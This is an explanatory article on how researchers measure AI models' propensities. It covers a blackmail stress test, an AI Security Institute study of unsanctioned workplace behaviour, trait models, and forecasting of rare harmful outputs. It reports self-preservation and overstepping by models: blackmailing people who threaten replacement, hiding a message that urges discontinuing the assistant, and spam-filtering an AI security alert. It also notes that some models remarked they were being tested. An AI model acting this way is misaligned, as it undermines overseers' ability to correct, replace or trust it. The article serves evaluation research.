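Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that the team had always presented it as a stress test, not as a description of normal use. Summerfield and colleagues say their criticisms don't apply to every paper. The blackmail study, for example, had a control condition, in which no model misbehaved.

The strength of the evidence depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its safety training stops a model from ever blackmailing anyone on its own initiative, a 96% blackmail rate in one contrived scenario refutes that. The claim that Claude Opus 4 is disposed to blackmail people who threaten to replace it covers a wide range of situations. To support it, the study would have to sample that range, but the researchers searched for a situation in which the model failed.

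### The UK study of 12 factors

The AI Security Institute published its own attempt at a more rigorous method in April 2026. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model could do something "unsanctioned", meaning that the people in charge would disapprove of it. For example, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant, and a spam filter could mark a security alert about AI as spam. Other language models judged whether the behaviour had occurred, using a description of it written for that workplace.

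The researchers varied 12 features independently of one another. They called six of them strategic because a system pursuing a goal of its own should respond to them.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions for or against misaligned actions |
| Whether the AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
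| Whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Label for the reasoning section |

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of unsanctioned behaviour:

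$$P(\text{unsanctioned} \mid F_1, \dots, F_{12}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}))}}$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for one model in one workplace, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of setting factor $i$ to the value $F_i$. Each effect multiplies the odds, the ratio of bad runs to good ones. If 12% of runs are bad, the odds are 12 to 88. A factor that doubles the odds makes them 24 to 88, or about 21%, and a second such factor makes them 48 to 88, or about 35%. Doubling the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 96% to about 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because going from 1% to 5% seems a much bigger change than going from 50% to 54%.

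The formula has no terms for combinations of factors. If a threat of replacement mattered only when nobody could read the model's reasoning, the regression would show a moderate, separate effect for each factor.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Giving the model a goal or introducing a conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the combinations of model and workplace where it had a clear effect.

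Overall, the strategic factors explained slightly more than half of what the 12 factors together could explain. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The researchers say it is unclear whether half is a lot. Whether the unsanctioned action would work had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions for their consequences. But the relevant clues were often subtle, and nobody checked whether the models had registered them.

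The most consistent trend was that more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts. The effect was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in a workplace scenario where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always complied when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification before sending anything. This counted as unsanctioned but could be sensible, so the trend may be less worrying than it sounds.

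### Relative and absolute rates

Järviniemi and colleagues study changes in the rate because a single rate fits too many explanations. Suppose a model resists shutdown in some elaborate scenario. It might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario might be a trick that could have produced almost any behaviour. If the model interferes just as often when nobody threatens it, self-preservation is a poor explanation. (The interference would then mimic a response to the threat, like the threats in the mailbox that contained a direct order.)

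A low rate is ambiguous too. A newly trained model that rarely interferes with its shutdown might have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it might have learned not to interfere with people's procedures. The model would behave differently in the two cases if it faced a threat that looked nothing like a shutdown.

The absolute rates in their data also vary so much between workplaces that an overall figure can mean little. GPT-5 never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 workplaces but did so in 30% of runs in the other, where an AI security analyst has to flag an incorrect automated decision. The researchers warn that confusion about the task may explain some of those cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one workplace with an email assistant and in none of 1,448 runs in another. The researchers ran some workplaces far more often than others, so a rate pooled across all of either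 model's runs would partly reflect how often they ran each one.

Relative rates don't show how often a behavior occurs, though. A factor that doubles the odds could raise a rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 or from 33% to 50%. A company deciding whether to let the mailbox model handle real mail needs to know which.

This method fits the distribution view better than the averaging view, since it measures how $P(y \mid x)$ changes with $x$. Järviniemi and colleagues want to go further and infer hidden properties, such as a tendency towards self-preservation, that would explain the changes. They acknowledge that they didn't manage to build an explicit model of how the systems make decisions. Their coefficients describe coarse features of the conditional distribution, and its causal basis remains unknown.

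### Circular analysis

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of these workplaces. Like Lynch's team, they had to modify the scenarios until some appeared, which creates a problem they call circular analysis.

Suppose a model writes threats in 10% of runs whether or not its mailbox includes news of a replacement. A researcher writes 20 versions of the mailbox with the news and runs each one ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one version produces three or more threats. If one does, the researcher keeps it, removes the news, runs it again and gets threats about 10% of the time. Removing the news appears to have cut the rate from 30% or more to 10%, but the first rate was high only by chance.

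Running the chosen version again with the news included would expose this kind of error, but not a subtler one. The chosen version may really produce threats 30% of the time because its particular combination of details happens to push the model that way. Almost any change to the combination, even to the sender's name, would then lower the rate. The researcher would still be wrong to conclude that the model has a general tendency to protect itself.

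Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each modification on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models. This should make the comparison between threatened and unthreatened models fairer, because the scenarios weren't tuned only to make a threatened model misbehave. It doesn't make the workplaces realistic, since the researchers still optimised them to produce bad behaviour. Some models, most often the Claude 4.5 models, also remarked that they were being tested.

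The same problem affects the blackmail study's control condition. The study adjusted its scenario with the threat in place, so some of the drop in blackmail from 96% to zero when the threat was removed could come from disturbing a finely tuned prompt. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could explain a good part of a smaller one.

### Traits with an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to measure a propensity as a hidden number, $\theta$, that predicts a model's behaviour on many different tasks. They start from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability from the questions they get right. More ability never makes performance worse, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle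 option is best. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would choose the 1% chance of $500.

Each question therefore has an ideal band of risk aversion, from $b_l$ to $b_u$. The probability of choosing the best option is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

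The first factor in the numerator falls towards zero when $\theta$ is too low, and the second when it is too high. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The band's half-width is $r$, and $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$ determines how steeply the probability falls at the edges, with $a$ as the basic steepness. In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1. If $a$ is 1, a model with $\theta = -1$ always chooses correctly. A model at 0 does so 90% of the time, one at the upper edge 54%, and one at 2 17%.

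The researchers used GPT-4.1 to assign a band to each question according to written guidelines. They then set $\theta$ to the value that made a model's actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They measured four tendencies in 12 models, with about 250 questions for each: preferring red to blue, avoiding risks, being introverted, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. They also instructed the models to be biased to varying degrees in each direction. The estimates mostly tracked the instructed bias, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and tendency, though GPT-4o and Nemotron did not fully follow instructions about introversion.

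For threats, the ideal band would normally have no lower limit, since no rate of threatening people is too low. The formula then reduces to an ordinary S-shaped curve.

A hidden trait is worth measuring only if it predicts something new. The researchers used ratings of the abilities each question demands to train a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, then added ratings of the tendencies each question demands. They used six existing benchmarks that weren't designed with these tendencies in mind, training the classifier on five and testing it on the sixth. The extra ratings improved its score by 0.019 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and helped for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

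The gains are small and come from ratings of the questions. The classifier didn't receive a model's estimated $\theta$, so the result supports the idea that tendencies matter on new tasks but doesn't directly show that $\theta$ carries over from one test to another.

The method assumes that a disposition is a trait with a single value, which produces different probabilities in different situations. This is a much stronger assumption than the distribution view requires. A model that plays a good doctor in 80% of conversations and a malicious one in the other 20% has no single value, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accept that some systems may need two parameters. Since an instruction shifts $\theta$, the trait also seems to belong to the weights and the instruction together. To describe the weights alone, a developer would have to report how $\theta$ changes from one instruction to another.

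### Forecasting the worst prompts

A company that expects a million requests may care most about the few prompts with the highest rates, like model B's one bad prompt. Jones and colleagues forecast these rates from a much smaller test. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, $p$, and convert it into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. According to extreme value theory, the highest scores in a large sample often rise linearly with the logarithm of the sample size, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

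Suppose the top 1% of prompts each have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing the behavior, and the top 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one run each would probably have found nothing.

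Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also wrote system prompts for many jobs and personalities and tested how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

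In most of the chemical and biological tests, $p$ was the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. Summing the probabilities of every wording, as for the threats in the mailbox, normally requires a great many samples. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so they don't cover users who change their requests in response to the model.

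Angell and colleagues address the first problem with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version $q$ that produces harmful outputs often, and sample $k$ texts from it. They then weight each text by how much less probable it is under the original model:

$$\hat{P}(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, f(y_i)$$

where $f(y_i)$ is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose for simplicity that there is only one possible threat, with a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the unsafe one. About 250 of 500 samples will contain it, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, which is 0.0001, as it should be. Plain sampling would probably have produced no threats at all in 500 runs. In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling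 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the weights.

They also showed how much a single greedy run can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Results like this depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, and Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a related problem in tests for scheming, where people discovered errors in automatic measures only by reading the transcripts.

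Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest rates among the remaining 70%, with good results. They split the requests at random, so many requests in the larger group were probably rewordings of requests in the smaller one. Predicting the highest rates on new subjects would be harder.

Researchers have since studied even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, which an ordinary error measure would hardly distinguish because they are all so close to zero. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts that make a model use excessive computing resources and estimating how common such prompts are. The method worked on ten open models and two frontier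 models.

All this work treats a rate of one in 100,000 as a real feature of the model even if nobody has ever seen the output, which fits the distribution view. It looks for the prompt in a given range where the disposition is strongest, however rare that prompt is, rather than averaging over the range. The result still depends on the stated distribution of prompts.

### Propensities in the EU's code of practice

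The distinction between capabilities and propensities also appears in European regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the few companies that provide the most advanced models. An appendix to this chapter lists both capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The listed capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight, and the propensities include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, lawlessness and a lack of reliable performance.

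This is close to how AI evaluators use the word, but the examples are of different kinds. Discriminatory bias usually shows up as a difference in average results between groups of people. A lack of reliable performance concerns how much the results vary, and it could come from a weak capability as easily as from a tendency. Misalignment with human intent seems more like an explanation of bad behaviour than a kind of behaviour.

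To test a model for "lawlessness", for example, a tester still has to decide which prompts to use and whether to report the average or the worst case. One company could measure the average rate of illegal actions over ordinary office tasks and find it close to zero, while another could forecast a rate of 40% for the same model on the worst of 100,000 prompts, and both could be correct.
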